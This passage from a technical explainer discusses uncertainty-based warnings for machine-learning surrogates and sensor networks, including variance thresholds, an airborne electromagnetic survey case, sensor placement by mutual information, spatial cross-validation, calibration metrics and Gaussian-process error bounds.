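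This method doesn't use the prediction error, so it doesn't guarantee that the predictions that pass are accurate. An engineer with a limit on error can instead calculate the threshold from that limit. If the operator of the pipe can tolerate an error of 5 °C and the standard deviations are well calibrated, the threshold for 95% confidence is 5/1.96 = 2.55 °C. In the earlier example, the epistemic standard deviation was 0.8 °C at 2 metres and 3 °C at 5 metres, so only the second position triggers a warning.

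The threshold can also be too high for the warning ever to go off. A tolerance of 10 °C gives a threshold of 5.1 °C, but the predictive standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a prior standard deviation of 5 °C never rises above 5 °C.

A threshold can also be too low. *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026) used a Gaussian process in place of a stochastic atomistic simulation, and ran the real simulation when the predictive variance exceeded a threshold. Each halving of the threshold added about the same number of real runs, and lower thresholds tended to reduce spurious oscillations in the result. But at a threshold of 0.01, the runtime climbed and the predictions became unreasonable. According to the paper, the threshold had dropped below the simulation's own random variance, and the Gaussian process was probably fitting noise.

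If the sizes of the standard deviations are unreliable, the engineer can set the threshold directly from the held-out errors. The engineer discards held-out cases one at a time, most uncertain first, until the error of the remaining cases is acceptable, and uses the uncertainty score at that point as the threshold. Tangsali and colleagues plot the remaining error as cases are discarded and compare this curve with the ideal one, obtained by discarding the cases with the largest actual errors first. The method needs some held-out cases with large errors, and cases that resemble the training data seldom include many. Only a test outside the training range can show whether any of these thresholds works there.

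### Unfamiliar ground in an airborne survey

*Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* goes through the whole procedure for airborne electromagnetic surveys. In these surveys, an aircraft transmits a pulsed magnetic field, which induces electric currents in the ground. A receiver trailing behind the aircraft records the decay of the field from those currents at fifteen times, called time gates. The record from one position is a sounding. The currents last longer in more conductive ground, so geophysicists interpret a sounding by searching for three-dimensional models of the ground's conductivity that would produce the same decay. The solver takes 38.8 seconds to compute the decay for one ground model, and each sounding requires thousands of them, so a neural network replaces the solver.

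Each training input is a ground model, a block of 32 × 32 × 24 cells, each with a conductivity value. The aircraft's map position is not an input, so the surrogate extrapolates when the geology is unlike that in its training models, even directly beneath an earlier flight line.

The researchers trained a deep ensemble of five networks. The score for a ground model is the networks' disagreement, averaged over the time gates:

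$$u = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{t=1}^{15}\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left(\hat{y}_t^{(m)}-\bar{y}_t\right)^2}$$

ŷ is network *m*'s prediction of the logarithm of the field at gate *t*, and ȳ is the average of the five networks' predictions. The score *u* measures only epistemic uncertainty, over a whole sounding. The threshold was the 95th percentile of *u* on validation data from the training region, Capricorn in Western Australia, and any sounding that scored above it would go to the full solver.

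They then tested the network on ground models for four other regions, built from each region's known geology. They used 125 test soundings per region and took the solver's results as the true answers.

| Region | Error (%) | Soundings flagged | Share flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capricorn (training region) | 5.2 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Wisconsin | 5.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Denmark | 6.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Zeeland | 11.8 | 21 | 16.8 |
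| Seward Peninsula, Alaska | 67.7 | 41 | 32.8 |

The familiar region produced about as many warnings as the threshold implies, the two regions with similar accuracy produced almost none, and the two with poor predictions produced many. The researchers conclude that the check flags only regions with poor predictions and wastes no solver time on good ones.

But about two thirds of the Seward soundings, 84 of 125, passed the check, and the paper does not report their error. If the 67.7% error for Seward is a median, like the study's other accuracy figures, then half of the Seward soundings had errors at least that large. Only a third were flagged, so at least a quarter of those that passed also had errors of 67.7% or more. The Seward models contain compact, strongly conducting bodies of graphite and sulfide in resistive rock, the kind of target that exploration companies look for.

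The share of warnings was a much better signal than any single warning. Ground like Capricorn's should trigger about six warnings in 125 soundings, give or take two or three. Counts of 21 and 41 are far outside that range. An operator who monitored the count would have reason to stop using the surrogate for the whole region, including the soundings that triggered no warning.

The score also became less informative as the model improved. Among soundings taken at the same flight height, the correlation between score and error was 0.485 for an earlier, less accurate ensemble and −0.014 for the later one. More accurate networks agree more closely, so less of their disagreement reflects error. An engineer should therefore repeat the correlation check and reset the threshold every time the model is retrained.

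On the real survey, the check flagged none of the soundings within the range of flight heights that the training covered. The score for each sounding was the networks' median disagreement on the 100 ground models that best fitted the record, chosen from the same 10,000 each time. All 10,000 came from the same geological assumptions as the training data, so the networks should agree on them whatever is really underground. The lack of flags is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A separate test compared the measured decays with the range that these assumptions can produce and rejected 63 of 190 flight lines, detecting unfamiliar ground that the networks' disagreement had missed.

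### Running the solver or withholding the prediction

Sending flagged cases to the solver works if the solver can handle the expected number. The solver would have needed about 26,300 years for the whole survey, so rerunning even 5% of cases would have taken roughly 1,300 years, making this fallback largely impractical at that scale.

Lakshmanan and Chopra set the threshold at the 75th percentile of their validation scores, so the solver takes over about a quarter of the runs. This roughly halved the remaining error. On the reaction front and the gas flow, their surrogate alone was 26 to 72 times as fast as the solver. If the solver takes its full time on a quarter of the runs, the combination can be only about 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast as the solver alone. A higher threshold makes the combination faster but lets more errors through.

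The solver's answers can also be used to improve the surrogate, as the program in the atomistic study did with its Gaussian process. In the airborne study, training on Seward ground models cut the error there from 67.7% to about 12%, a far larger improvement than flagging a third of the soundings gave.

The fallback is also useful inside a statistical fit, where a sampling algorithm needs a prediction for each set of parameter values it tries. *AI-assisted modeling and Bayesian inference of unpolarized quark transverse momentum distributions* (2026) used eight networks to approximate a particle physics calculation. When the spread of their predictions exceeded a calibrated threshold, the program ran the exact calculation instead. The networks therefore supplied the predictions in the middle of the plausible range, where the sampler draws most of its samples.

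With physical sensors there is often no solver to call. The pipe's operator can leave the 5-metre position blank on the display or send someone to measure the temperature there with a handheld thermometer. If an automatic controller reads the value, it needs a rule for what to do when no number arrives. The safe choice is usually to act as though the temperature were at the worst end of its plausible range.

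### Where to put the next sensor

If warnings keep coming from the same place, the lasting remedy is to add a sensor, and the obvious position is the point of highest variance. A known flaw of this rule is that it tends to put sensors at the edges of the domain. With the five thermometers at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 metres, a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 metre, a prior standard deviation of 5 °C and no noise, the predictive standard deviation is 4.86 °C at 5 metres and 4.93 °C at 10 metres. The rule therefore puts the sixth thermometer at the end of the pipe.

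Half of the information from a thermometer at 10 metres would concern positions beyond the pipe. That thermometer removes 30% of the variance summed over every whole metre from 0 to 10, while one at 5 metres removes 36%.

Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, showed that this happens generally. Choosing the point of highest variance again and again favours sensors that are as far from each other as possible, and these end up along the borders of the area, where they waste part of their information. The alternative that they develop, which Caselton and Zidek proposed in 1984, is to choose the positions that reveal most about the positions without sensors. The formal name for that quantity is mutual information. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large problems, so they add one sensor at a time, each time choosing the candidate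 position *y* with the largest ratio

$$\frac{V(y \mid \text{sensors placed so far})}{V(y \mid \text{all other positions without sensors})}$$

The numerator is the ordinary variance at *y*. The denominator is the variance that would remain at *y* if every other empty position had a sensor and the existing sensors were removed. The denominator is small when *y* is strongly correlated with its empty neighbours, so a reading at *y* is informative about them. With candidates at every whole metre of the pipe, the ratio is 2.7 at 5 metres and 1.5 at 10 metres, so the new thermometer goes into the gap.

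They proved that, on a fine enough grid of candidates, this procedure achieves at least about 63% of the best possible mutual information. On a problem with 16 positions, small enough to find the best answer, it came within 5% of that answer. They also tested both rules on temperatures from 46 sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley and daily rainfall from 167 regions of Washington and Oregon. They used each rule to choose a few of the sensors, then predicted the readings of the rest. Mutual information gave smaller errors in almost all cases. For rainfall, the variance rule often needed several more sensors to be as accurate.

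Their method needs a good estimate of how the temperatures at all the candidate positions vary together, which they got from a dense network of sensors. The pipe's operator has five thermometers and would have to assume the correlations. The choice of model also mattered, since on the laboratory data a nonstationary model fitted to 10 sensors predicted about as well as a stationary one fitted to 40.

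Jakkala and Akella (2023), in *Efficient Sensor Placement from Regression with Sparse Gaussian Processes*, also report that the variance rule tends to place sensors near the borders. They avoid the slow search over a grid by fitting a Gaussian process with a few inducing points, the artificial training points described earlier, and placing the sensors at the fitted locations of those points. On four real datasets, the placements were at least as good as those of earlier methods and took much less time to compute.

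The variance rule can still work with some restrictions. Chakraborty, Kim and Maulik (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion*, built a surrogate that produces an ensemble of forecasts of a turbulent flow, then corrects them with readings from simulated sensors. They place each sensor where the forecasts disagree most, but exclude positions at or near the walls and enforce a minimum gap between sensors. They also prove that a sensor at the point of highest variance maximises a guaranteed minimum reduction in error. The guarantee counts only the improvement at that point, but on the pipe 5 metres is the better choice because of the improvement at neighbouring points.

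In the main test, air flowed over a downward step, and most of the forecasting difficulty was in a thin layer behind the step. Twenty sensors placed by this rule cut the forecast error by 27.7% on average, while 100 randomly placed sensors cut it by 26.0%. In turbulence that was statistically the same everywhere, 50 sensors cut the error by 96.0% with the rule and 95.7% without it. Variance is therefore a helpful guide to placing sensors when the difficulty is concentrated in one area.

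Those sensors moved at every time step, which real ones seldom can. With 50 sensors behind the step, moving them cut the error by 38.8%, while choosing positions once from the spread of a preliminary forecast cut it by 31.3%. Random positions, redrawn at each time step, cut it by 21.9%. The ensembles' spread was less than a quarter of their typical error throughout. This didn't hurt placement, which depends only on which points have the most spread, but a threshold based on an error limit would have failed badly with the same ensembles without calibration.

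All these rules treat every position as equally important. *Matching Urban Flood Sensor Placement to Monitoring Objectives* (Cheng, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,576 possible sites for a single water-depth sensor in a simulated flood near Detroit. The best sites for predicting the depth at one point an hour later were close to that point, but the best site for predicting the average or maximum depth over a district could be well outside it. An operator who cares only about the temperature at the outlet of the pipe should put the sixth thermometer at 10 metres after all.

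## Testing the warning where there are no sensors

A threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary held-out scores fixes how often familiar cases set off the warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning goes off in a gap in the data. To test that, the engineer has to create a gap by removing some measurements or simulations, refit the model, and compare the variance at the removed points with the error there.

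### Why a random split flatters the warning

Modellers usually pick the test data at random, often a fifth of the rows. Suppose each of the pipe's five thermometers logs one reading a minute for a day, 7,200 readings in all. For about 96% of the test readings, the training set will contain the same thermometer's reading from a minute earlier or later, so a model that repeats that reading will do well. The errors will be about as large as the thermometer noise, and the bands will fit them. This test does not show whether the bands fit the errors at the bare flange at 5 metres.

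*FieldFormer* (2025), a paper on reconstructing fields from sparse sensor networks, distinguishes filling in missing readings from known sensors from predicting the field away from every sensor. The paper treats holding out entire sensors as a practical stand-in for the second task when the whole field has not been measured.

Choosing the test sensors at random can still make the model look more accurate than it is, because sensors often stand in clusters. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) explain in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that, under a random split, a test point is about as far from the nearest training point as neighbouring sensors are from each other. If the sensors are clustered, most of the map lies much farther from any of them, so the test covers only locations that are easier to predict. They cite a study of forest biomass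 in central Africa in which the model explained 53% of the variation under one way of splitting the data and 14% under another.

A random test set is more misleading for a warning than for an accuracy score. It contains few points with both high variance and large error, which are the points the warning is meant to catch. A warning that could never detect a gap in sensor coverage may therefore look faultless.

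Mohamed and Gong (2025), in *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction*, ran both kinds of test on fine-particle readings from 1,013 low-cost air-quality sensors in California. They held out a random fifth of the sensors at a time in one test and whole blocks of the map in the other.

| Model | Error, random split | Error, blocks | Coverage of 95% bands, random split | Coverage of 95% bands, blocks |
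|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on neighbours' readings and a kriging prediction | 0.083 | 0.18 | 97% | 85% |
| Random forest (many averaged decision trees), same inputs | 0.099 | 0.14 | 96% | 94% |
| Gaussian process | 0.41 | 0.53 | 89% | 92% |

In the random test, the regression's coverage was closer to 95% than the Gaussian process's. In the block test, the Gaussian process's coverage was closer, because the regression's error more than doubled and its bands did not widen enough. The Gaussian process was much less accurate in both tests, but its bands widened as its errors grew. Mohamed and Gong used the random test for their main results, which was reasonable because they wanted to interpolate within a dense network. But those results are a poor basis for choosing a warning, because they favor the regression.

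### Leaving out sensors, blocks and conditions

The simplest alternative is to leave out one sensor at a time. On the pipe, with thermometers at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 metres, each thermometer has another one metre away. With the same Gaussian process used to choose a sixth thermometer, the predictive standard deviation at the left-out thermometer is between 2.97 and 3.98 °C. At 5 and 10 metres, where the operator needs the warning, it is 4.86 and 4.93 °C, so leaving out one sensor at a time doesn't test the warning at variances that high.

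Leaving out more sensors extends the range of distances tested. If the operator predicts the reading at 3 metres without the thermometer at 2 metres, the nearest remaining one is 2 metres away and another is on the far side, much as at 5 metres. Predicting the reading at 1 metre without the thermometer at 2 metres leaves all the data on one side, as at 10 metres. The standard deviation is 4.95 °C in both cases. This procedure is called buffered leave-one-out testing. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) describes 500 such tests, enough to cover all the distances at which the model would have to predict.

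Larger networks allow whole blocks. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) gives a recipe, which the researchers used on norovirus measurements from 152 sewage treatment works:

1. Lay a regular grid over the map and group the sites that share a cell.
2. Choose the cell size to match roughly the distance over which the measurements stay correlated.
3. Assign the cells to ten sets.
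4. Hold out each set in turn and fit the model to the other nine.

The same model can have a higher error when tested on whole regions without data than on scattered locations. For a model that predicted survey non-return rates in small districts, *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) reports a typical error of 3.9 percentage points with random sets of districts held out and 5.0 with whole regions held out. The shape of the gap also matters, even when the number of sensors is the same. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Spatiotemporal Field Diffusion with Sparse Supervision* (2026) reports that, with sensors on 10% of a field, clustering them so that one large region is empty can quadruple the error compared with scattering them.

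Gouveia, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)*, map daily air temperature in Rio de Janeiro from official stations, cheap networked sensors and private weather stations. Their model is a Gaussian process with extra terms for things like elevation. To test extrapolation, they removed all the stations in each of the city's five planning areas in turn and predicted the temperatures there from the remaining stations. They left out regions rather than single stations because a single station's neighbours would stay in the training set and make the model look better at extrapolating than it is. The nearest remaining station was typically 8.4 km away.

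Those regions were big enough to match the correlation distance in only one of the three months tested. The model's estimate of that distance was 7.7 km in January 2025, 15 km in June and 37 km in November. But Gouveia and colleagues found that this estimate varied considerably with their prior assumptions, so the rule of matching blocks to the correlation distance depends on a number that sparse sensors determine poorly. Distance from the nearest remaining station was also an unreliable guide to error, which rose with distance in some regions and fell in others.

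Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that holding out blocks overstates the error of a map whose sensors are spread evenly, because it creates gaps that the real map doesn't have. On the pipe, leaving out the thermometers at 7 and 8 metres means the model must predict 4 and 5 metres from the nearest remaining thermometer, but with all the thermometers in place, no point is more than 2 metres from one. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing held-out sets whose distances from the training data match the distances over which the finished map must predict. In simulations of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, this method estimated the map's error well for three layouts of training points. For a fourth, in which the model had to predict an entirely new area, all three ways of splitting the data, including this one, underestimated the error.

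A warning test that is too hard does less harm than one that is too easy. The test should show how variance and error rise together, so it needs points at short, medium and long distances from the sensors.

Surrogates of simulators have no map to divide, so the engineer leaves a range of conditions out of training, such as the highest flow rates or one category of design. Sensor networks need this test too if the model takes the readings as its input. If the model of the pipe was trained only on summer records, the engineer should test it on a winter of readings before anyone relies on its warning in January.

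The engineer must not use the held-out data in any earlier step, including fitting the length scales and the calibration factor. Tangsali and colleagues recommend four separate datasets besides the training set, one each for choosing the model, calibrating it, testing it on familiar cases and testing it on the shifts expected in use.

### What each measure answers

Once the held-out errors are in, several measures can summarise them, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

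| Measure | Question | Value to aim for | Changes if one factor rescales every standard deviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% bands | Are the bands wide enough? | 95% | Yes |
| Root-mean-square standardised error | How far off is their width? | 1 | Yes |
| Rank correlation | Are the errors larger where the variance is higher? | Close to 1 | No |
| AUROC | Do unfamiliar cases score higher than familiar ones? | Close to 1 | No |
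| Growth ratio | Does the standard deviation rise as fast as the error? | 1 | No |

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the band. According to *A Bayesian Multisource Fusion Model for Spatiotemporal PM2.5 in an Urban Setting* (2025), coverage below the stated level means the model underestimates the variability, if its predictions are unbiased, and coverage above it means the model overestimates the uncertainty. In Rio, Gouveia and colleagues found that bands meant to cover 90% of values contained 51% of the held-out readings in January, 32% in June and 33% in November.

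Those figures are low partly because the bands described the air temperature at a place and left out the quirks of an individual station (a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 °C) and the noise of its sensor. Adding both would widen the bands considerably. A rough calculation from the reported errors, assuming they were normally distributed, gives coverage of about 70 to 80%, so the missing terms probably explain most but not all of the shortfall. Before testing coverage, the engineer has to decide whether the band should contain the true field or the next reading.

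Coverage counts misses without measuring them. Suppose that the model gives a standard deviation of 2 °C at three held-out thermometers and the errors are 1, 2 and 6 °C. The 95% band contains two of the three. If the last error were 60 °C, the count would be the same. The standardised error is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, here 0.5, 1 and 3, and its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 1^2 + 3^2}{3}} = 1.85$$

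With the 60 °C error, the score would be 17.3. It uses the same formula as the calibration factor *s*, so the rescaled bands always score exactly 1 on the calibration data. On any other data, the score shows whether the factor still fits.

To compute the rank correlation, the engineer ranks the held-out points by predicted standard deviation and by size of error, then correlates the two rankings. Bands of constant width can have perfect coverage but no rank correlation. The choice of points to rank together determines what the correlation tests. Tangsali and colleagues rank the points on each car separately, which tests whether the predicted standard deviation shows where on that car the prediction is weak, but not whether it works as a warning about the whole car.

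The AUROC, which van Amersfoort and colleagues used on photographs, does test a warning about whole cases. A value of 0.5 again means no better than chance. The AUROC doesn't depend on the prediction error, so it can be high even when the bands are far too narrow.

Tangsali and colleagues introduced the growth ratio for this reason:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}/\sigma_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{out}}/E_{\text{in}}}$$

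Here σ is the average predicted standard deviation and *E* is the root-mean-square error, each computed separately for cases inside and outside the training region. If the error doubles from inside to outside and the standard deviation rises by half, *G* is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

### Cars with an unfamiliar rear end

In an August 2026 NVIDIA study, Tangsali and colleagues applied all of these measures to the same networks. On car shapes, they compared a Gaussian process on learned features, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs per car, and a deep ensemble of five, all with the same network design. They trained all three only on fastbacks, whose roof slopes down to the tail. They then tested them on 100 unseen fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, whose rear shape is fairly similar, and 100 estatebacks, whose tail is much blunter.

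Before any rescaling, the bands on fastbacks were too narrow for every method. The standardised error was 1.25 for the Gaussian process, 3.05 for the ensemble and 4.27 for dropout, and the 95% bands covered 90%, 68% and 51% of the points respectively. Only the Gaussian process had the advantage of a learned residual variance. If dropout's errors had been normal and its bands too narrow by the same factor everywhere, they would have covered about 35% of the points. The actual coverage was 51%, so the bands must have been adequate at many points and far too narrow at others.

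A calibration factor fitted on 100 other fastbacks brought all three methods to a standardised error of about 1 and a coverage of about 95% on the fastback test cars. Tests on the unfamiliar cars gave the following results, with the growth figures for pressure on estatebacks:

| Method | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estatebacks | Growth in error | Growth in standard deviation | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
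| Gaussian process, total variance | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.235 | 1.039 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian process, epistemic variance | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.235 | 1.038 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.183 | 1.029 | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.346 | 1.108 | 0.82 |

From fastbacks to estatebacks, the Gaussian process's pressure error rose by 23.5% but its standard deviation rose by only 3.9%, so the first growth ratio is 1.039/1.235 = 0.84.

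No method could tell notchbacks, which an engineer would call unfamiliar, from the familiar fastbacks. This was not a serious failure, because the network's pressure error was only 4 to 5% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks.

Estatebacks were a fairer test, and the ensemble was clearly best on them, with an AUROC of 0.88. Even so, if the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the fastback scores would flag only about half of the estatebacks. The same threshold rule would flag about a fifth with an AUROC of 0.72, and about one in seven with 0.65.

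The ensemble had the highest AUROC and the lowest growth ratio. Its score rose by 11% while its error rose by 35%, but a rise of 11% is easy to detect if fastbacks all score about the same. Its rescaled bands still held up best. On estatebacks their standardised error was 1.06 with 95% coverage, against 1.13 and 93% for dropout and 1.34 and 91% for the Gaussian process. The bands could hold up despite the low growth ratio because that ratio compares averages for pressure alone, and a few large errors can dominate it. The standardised error divides each error by the standard deviation at the same point and also includes friction on the car's surface.

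An engineer could still use the variance within each car to see which parts of an estateback prediction to distrust, even when the score for the whole car gave little sign of trouble. The within-car rank correlation on estatebacks was 0.71 for the Gaussian process's total variance, 0.57 for dropout and 0.56 for the ensemble, all within 0.02 of the fastback figures.

Tangsali and colleagues retrained the Gaussian process and dropout versions three times from different random starts, and the results changed little. They did not repeat the ensemble's training, so some of its lead could be due to chance in how its five members turned out.

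### Airfoils beyond the trained angles

In a second test, the researchers left a range of angles of attack, the angles at which air meets a wing, out of training. The data were simulations of air flowing around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. The researchers trained on 645 cases with angles from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees and fitted the calibration factors on 159 more from the same range. The 196 test cases went up to 2.5 degrees beyond that range at either end. This test did not use an ensemble.

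| Measure | Gaussian process, total variance | Gaussian process, epistemic variance | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, outside against inside the range | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation outside the range | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Growth ratio | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Standardised error inside the range, before rescaling | 1.09 | not reported | 1.18 |
| Standardised error outside the range, after rescaling | 4.66 | not reported | 2.05 |

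Epistemic variance detected the new angles better than total variance, as expected if the residual part mostly tracks the usual model error. At an AUROC of 0.91, a 95th-percentile threshold would catch roughly six in ten of the unfamiliar cases, under the same assumption about the scores as before.

The bands, which use total variance, were nearly right inside the range before any correction but failed badly outside it. Two and a half degrees outside, the standardised error was 4.66. If the errors were normal, 95% bands that narrow would contain about a third of the true values. Dropout's standardised error was lower, at 2.05, but its predictions were poor everywhere, with an average relative error of 18% inside the range and 19% outside, compared with 8.5% and 15% for the Gaussian process version. A model that is already inaccurate inside the range has less room to get worse outside it,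 so its bands can seem to remain reliable there.

The growth ratio of 0.70 implies a much smaller problem than the standardised error of 4.66. If every band had been too narrow by the same proportion, the standardised error would have been about 1.4. The higher value suggests that the worst misses, relative to the bands, came at points where the stated standard deviation was very small. An average over the whole field hides such points, so a test report should include both measures and a map of where the bands failed.

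Averages over cases can hide failures too. In the crash study, the researchers pooled the results for seven held-out designs at 185 measuring points around the driver and passenger. After rescaling, the Gaussian process's 95% bands covered 93% of the displacements and dropout's covered 98%. In two of the seven runs, dominated by the structure springing back, the Gaussian process's error was 3.54 times as large as in the other five, but its standard deviation was the same. For dropout, the error was 1.77 times as large and the standard deviation was 17% smaller. Seven runs are very few, but a table of error and standard deviation for each run showed this failure, which the pooled coverage figures did not.

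### Why one rescaling factor cannot repair the bands

Multiplying every standard deviation by *s* during calibration does not change the growth ratio, because *s* cancels in its numerator, (*s*σ_out)/(*s*σ_in). A growth ratio of 0.70 therefore stays 0.70 after calibration.

On the airfoils, the bands outside the range had to be widened by a further factor of 4.66. Applying that factor everywhere would make the bands inside the range nearly five times too wide, cutting the standardised error there from about 1 to 0.21. It also wouldn't improve the warning, because a threshold set at a percentile of the held-out scores would grow by the same factor as the scores.

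A separate factor for the outside would work on average, but fitting it requires true values from outside, and an engineer who has those can train on them. Without them, a good AUROC is still useful, because deciding to withhold the prediction or run the solver doesn't require knowing how large the error is.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoRF-AST*, tried to get the second factor from the sensors already installed. They simulated a bridge deck with 40 sensor positions and trained surrogates on a mixture of nine traffic patterns to reconstruct the bending across the deck. They then tested the surrogates under eight patterns one at a time, such as night traffic or overloaded lorries. Their correction uses past readings under the new traffic to estimate whether the structure is responding more or less strongly than in training, then widens or narrows the bands to suit, leaving the prediction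 unchanged. Because the bridge was simulated, they could check the bands at all 16,344 grid points without sensors.

Feng and colleagues averaged the gap between stated and actual coverage over nine band widths. The correction cut this gap from 5.4 percentage points to 2.4 for their own model, but raised it from 13.5 to 15.4 for a deep ensemble of ten networks and from 8.4 to 10.2 for a third model. Under heavy traffic the correction widens the bands, which helped their model because its bands were too narrow. The other two models' bands were already too wide. Readings from the 40 sensors gave the size of the change in traffic, but Feng and colleagues needed the true field to find out which models the correction would help, and the true field isn't available for a real bridge.

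### Errors that no test reaches

All these tests need a true value at the held-out point, so they can use only places that have had a sensor and conditions that have been measured or simulated. Places that are too hot, too exposed or too hard to reach for a sensor often differ in ways that affect the error. On the ferry quay, leaving out one accelerometer at a time tested only positions where an accelerometer could be mounted, which excluded many of the points where ferries strike.

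In the Rio study, two models with similar accuracy on held-out regions gave very different estimates of heat exposure. Gouveia and colleagues compared their model with LCZ4r, an existing method that interpolates temperatures using land-use classes. When whole regions were left out, the difference in accuracy was within the statistical noise in all three months. They also used both models to estimate how many residents lived in areas where the median temperature exceeded 32 °C on 18 November 2023, the hottest day in their data. Their model gave 4.29 million, with a 95% interval from 2.92 to 5.13 million, while LCZ4r gave 0.16 million. At least one of the two is badly wrong in places without stations, and Gouveia and colleagues say that the current network cannot show which. They suggest taking new measurements, such as with sensors carried through the streets.

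A more cautious response is to withhold predictions where the test does not apply. Linnenbrink and colleagues describe the "area of applicability", which covers the locations whose inputs are at least as similar to the training data as the held-out points were. In their simulations, test scores matched the true error better inside this area than over the whole map. But the method compares only the model's inputs. It cannot distinguish two stretches of pipe with the same diameter, flow and outdoor temperature, even if one has lost its insulation.

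Every split of the five thermometers into training and test sets will miss the temperature dip at the flange, because each split tests only how well readings from insulated pipe predict temperatures on insulated pipe.

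## Why low variance does not guarantee low error

Where testing fails, the operator might look for a mathematical guarantee instead. Gaussian processes have an error bound that holds everywhere on the pipe, even where nobody can install a thermometer, but calculating it requires a number that the operator doesn't have.

### The error bound and its unknown factor

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), a book-length review, gives the bound for noise-free readings:

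$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \;\le\; \lVert f\rVert\,\sqrt{V(x)}$$

Here *f* is the true function and μ is the prediction, both measured as deviations from the assumed mean. √*V* is the posterior standard deviation, which the earlier formula computes from sensor positions. ‖*f*‖ is the norm of *f* in the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The bound requires *f* to belong to that space.

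The space contains every curve that one can build by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred at different points, *f*(*x*) = Σ α*ᵢk*(*x*, *xᵢ*), together with the limits of such sums. The weights determine the norm:

$$\lVert f\rVert^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

With a prior standard deviation of 5 °C, a 10 °C bump as wide as the kernel has a norm of 10/5 = 2. Building a narrower bump from kernels requires large positive and negative weights that almost cancel, which raises the norm. If the bump is too narrow for the kernel, no weighted sum of kernels reproduces it and its norm is infinite.

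In this space, the value of a function at *x* equals its inner product with the kernel centred at *x*. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, so the error is the inner product of *f* with the difference between the kernel at *x* and the same weighted sum of the kernels at the sensors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the error is at most the norm of *f* times the norm of that difference, and the second norm is exactly √*V*(*x*). The standard deviation is the largest error at *x* that a function of norm 1 can produce, and this result does not depend on probability.

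For the pipe, suppose that the mean function is exactly right except for the 10-degree dip at the bare flange. The prediction at 5 metres is then 10 °C too high. The bound on that error depends on the kernel:

| Kernel | Length scale (m) | Norm of the dip | Standard deviation at 5 m (°C) | Bound at 5 m (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.00 | 11.0 |
| Squared-exponential | 1 | infinite | 4.86 | none |
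| Matérn 3/2 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.89 | 13.7 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 2 | 6.1 | 3.68 | 22.6 |

The squared-exponential space includes the dip only if the length scale is below about 0.57 metres, which is √2 times the dip's width of 0.4 metres. The theorem therefore does not apply to the flange at the 1-metre length scale used in the earlier examples. The Matérn space includes the dip at any length scale. Doubling the length scale lowers the standard deviation but raises the norm by a larger factor, so the bound gets looser.

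According to the review, a smoother kernel generally raises the risk that the true function lies outside the kernel's space. The bound also fits awkwardly with the Gaussian process, because a random curve drawn from the process almost surely lies outside that space and has an infinite norm.

The operator can't calculate any of the norms in the table without knowing the shape of the dip. The readings do determine the norm of the fitted curve, but using it instead would underestimate the true norm, according to earlier work cited in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). On the pipe it would be far too small. The dip changes the readings at 3 and 7 metres by 0.00004 °C, so the fitted curve has a norm of about 0.00001, and the supposed bound at 5 metres would be 0.00005 °C.

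The people who have worked hardest on this problem study safe Bayesian optimisation, in which a program tunes something like a robot controller by trial and must never try a dangerous setting. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, tries a setting only if a lower bound on the predicted performance is acceptable. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a bound for noisy readings, in which the standard deviation is multiplied by

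$$\beta = \lVert f\rVert + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\det(I+K/\lambda)}{\delta}\right)}$$

*R* limits the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails somewhere. With the five thermocouples, a 1-metre length scale and δ = 5%, the second term is about 5.8. Even for a function with a norm of 1, the band would have to extend 33 °C either side of the prediction at 5 metres. The band is so wide partly because the bound has to hold at every position at once.

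As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced this factor with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reports that some control engineers do the same, multiplying the standard deviation by a constant because finding a limit on the norm is a largely unsolved problem. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that guessing too high a norm makes the search over-cautious, while guessing too low a norm can make it unsafe.

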